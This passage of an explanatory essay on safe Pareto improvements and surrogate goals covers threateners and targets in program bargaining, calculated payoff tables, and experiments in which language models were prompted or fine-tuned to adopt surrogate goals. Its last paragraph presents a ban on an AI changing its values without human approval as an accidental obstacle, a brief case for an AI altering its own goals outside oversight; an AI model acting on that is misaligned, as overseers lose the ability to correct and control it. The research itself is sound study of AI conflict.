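- A program that doesn't end up renegotiating will treat a renegotiating program just as it would have treated that program's default.
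- The other player won't respond to the added fallback by withdrawing improvements that it would otherwise have accepted.

The proof also assumes that players know each other's payoffs, choose their programs simultaneously, and add the fallback when doing so doesn't change their expected payoff.

The assumption about withdrawals now looks doubtful. Macé and colleagues added a note to *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, their plain-language account of the result, calling the argument for the assumption "pretty questionable" and crediting Lukas Finnveden with the objection. The problem, according to DiGiovanni's agenda, is that the programs offer the fallback unconditionally, so a counterpart has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively.

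For example, suppose the threatener would have settled for mutual defection after a clash, but could hold out for mutual cooperation. Without the fallback, holding out gets it 10 if the target agrees and −100 if not, so it needs to be more than 95.5% sure the target will agree. If it can count on a fallback of 2, it needs to be only 37.5% sure. The paper proposes offering the fallback only to programs that don't exploit it in this way, and describes this repair as promising but not yet confirmed to work.

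### Will an accidental threatener accept the substitute?

These proposals all depend on the threatener recognising the substitute. A strategic threatener has reason to do so if the substitute leaves it no worse off. This holds even if it installed its rule without first looking at this target, provided it can still change how it carries out threats. If it bound itself to press the real Nuke button after any refusal, it may have ruled out a substitute before anyone proposed one.

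An accidental threatener's code may contain only the Nuke rule. Such a program won't detect that the target would mind Burn just as much, and it has no proposals to compare with the target's. A renegotiating target will detect that the other program can't renegotiate and will fall back on its own default, so it still has to choose between giving in and refusing.

Other accidental threateners may be more flexible. A program that acquired the rule through a quirk of training might still be able to understand a less harmful alternative. A vengeful person might understand the alternative but reject it because he wants the target to suffer.

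The table gives an original calculation of how much partial acceptance helps. It assumes that strategic threateners respond to the target as before, and that accidental threateners either leave the target with 0 after a refusal or press Nuke.

| Accidental threateners that accept the substitute | Target's average after refusing an accidental threatener | Always refusing beats always giving in if x is below |
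|---|---|---|
| None | −100 | 7.27% |
| 50% | −50 | 13.3% |
| 90% | −10 | 40% |
| 99% | −1 | 72.7% |
| All | 0 | 80% |

Even if nine in ten accept, the threshold gets only about halfway to 80%, because the remaining explosions are so costly.

A target might try to push threateners towards Burn by giving in to Nuke less often. Oesterheld and colleagues mention this option, but warn that it makes the agent's behaviour worse if the threatener ignores the surrogate goal, perhaps out of incompetence. An accidental threatener would also ignore the surrogate goal. If the target lowered its surrender probability for Nuke from 95% to 90%, such threateners would cause twice as many explosions.

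The target also cannot safely give in to every remaining Nuke rule on the grounds that strategic threateners now prefer Burn. If it did, strategic threateners would go back to Nuke, as they would with any other exception for accidents.

Someone who controls the button could protect the target from every kind of threatener. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) considers a friend who must choose which game two players will play without knowing how they will play it. In the running game, such a friend could disconnect Nuke and take 100 points from anyone who pressed it. An accidental program would keep pressing the button despite the change, but the target would no longer be blown up. This is the simplest way to get the full 80% threshold, though few targets have a friend with that much control.

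### Does cheaper conflict encourage threats?

Disconnecting the button without a fine can make extortion more attractive. In the example with 1,000 encounters, it raised the threateners' average from 9.25 to 14.25. A strategic threatener gets 10 without extortion, so it would not have extorted this target before the agreement but would afterwards. The target would then average 1.9 against that threatener, instead of the 10 it would otherwise have received. The agreement is "safe" for a given pair of programs, but it can change which programs people choose.

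The following figures, also an original calculation, assume that every threatener accepts the substitute and knows about it beforehand.

| What follows a refusal | Target gets | Threatener gets | Threatener's average if the target gives in 95% of the time | Highest safe surrender probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuke | −100 | −100 | 9.25 | 95.7% |
| Burn | 0 | −100 | 9.25 | 95.7% |
| Both walk away | 0 | 0 | 14.25 | 66.7% |
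| Pareto meet minimum | 2 | 2 | 14.35 | 61.5% |

Threateners' own losses deter them, so a substitute that spares only the target doesn't attract more threateners. Burn is such a substitute, and an agreement could imitate it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld study arrangements in which players destroy some of their payoff, transfer it to each other, or make payments to an outsider, much like an insurance contract. If the threatener had to pay an outsider 99 after a disconnected Nuke, it would end up with −99 and the target with 0. In their experiments, allowing players to take these actions worked substantially better than earlier methods.

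If both sides simply walk away, the target can restore deterrence by giving in less often, for example 66% of the time. But the target is then bargaining harder because conflict has become less harmful, which threateners have reason to fear. Suppose a threatener is already committed to the Nuke rule and expects the target to give in 97% of the time, for an average payoff of 11.55. If the target gives in only 66% of the time once they have an agreement, the threatener's average falls to 9.9, so it would rather not sign.

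DiGiovanni's condition for reassurance, participation independence, requires each side's demands to be the same as they would have been if the other had refused to take part. A stricter condition, foreknowledge independence, requires them to be the same as if that side had known in advance that the other would refuse. For example, an agent might demand 60% of a pie whether or not its counterpart takes part, but would have chosen to demand 50% if it hadn't expected participation. That agent satisfies only the looser condition. DiGiovanni leaves open whether the stricter one is necessary.

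Both conditions concern what an agent would have done in circumstances that never arose. Friendly faced the same problem in reassuring Clippy, and examining an agent's current source code may not resolve it.

The target has the same difficulty in reverse. It would like to offer a gentle fallback only to threateners that would have the Nuke rule even without the offer, so that the offer doesn't create more threateners with the rule. To do this, it would have to know why each threatener has the rule, but it was trying to limit the damage without knowing that.

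Surrogate goals might make verification easier. If the target hands all its decisions to an agent with the new goal, others may need to check only that the goal has changed. But it matters when the target adopts the goal. An agent that already minds Burn as much as Nuke has a reason not to provoke either. If the original target chooses its demands first and adopts the surrogate goal later, it can demand more without fearing the consequences.

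Private information also causes problems. Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, points out that the two sides may not know how attractive the substitute threat is relative to the real one. If Burn is worse for the threatener than the target thinks, the threatener will stay with Nuke. Sharing the information can also be dangerous. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, describe a country that could prevent a war by letting inspectors see how strong its army is, but doing so would also reveal a weak point to attack. They propose programs that disclose such information only to programs bound to use it as agreed.

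### Experiments with language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could adopt a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4, each with an ordinary threat and a substitute that would cost the threatener the same. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. The ordinary threat is to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant, and the substitute is to burn the company's own money. The researchers measured how often a model gave in to the ordinary threat without a surrogate goal and how often it gave in to the substitute with one.

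They compared these approaches:

- A simple prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- A three-step method used separate prompts to detect a substitute threat, translate it into the ordinary one, and respond to the translation. The prompt for the response didn't mention surrogate goals, so the model had no reason to treat the threat as harmless.
- Fine-tuning trained GPT-3.5 on examples in which it responded to the substitute as it would have responded to the ordinary threat.

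Fine-tuning matched the original responses best. The three-step method was close behind, and the simple prompt was much worse. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 further scenarios, money was at risk of burning but nobody was making a threat, so the surrogate goal should not have affected the models' choices. The three-step method changed those choices by at most about 1–5%, depending on the model, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning.

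In early trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones. This weakness would matter to a real target. The researchers had to instruct the models not to give in to pointless threats, because a surrogate goal can't be tested on a model that gives in to anything.

The experiments used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now old, so the comparison between methods is more informative than the models' scores. They also tested only how the target responds, not whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal or which of the two threats it would choose.

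Research on newer models has begun with a different question, whether they would rule out such arrangements by mistake. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer ones, and DiGiovanni (2026), in *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, describes how to begin. DiGiovanni's agenda reports, from informal experience, that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of background material. Developers could also rule them out by accident. For instance, a strict ban on an AI changing its values without human approval would prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal in an emergency when no human could be reached.
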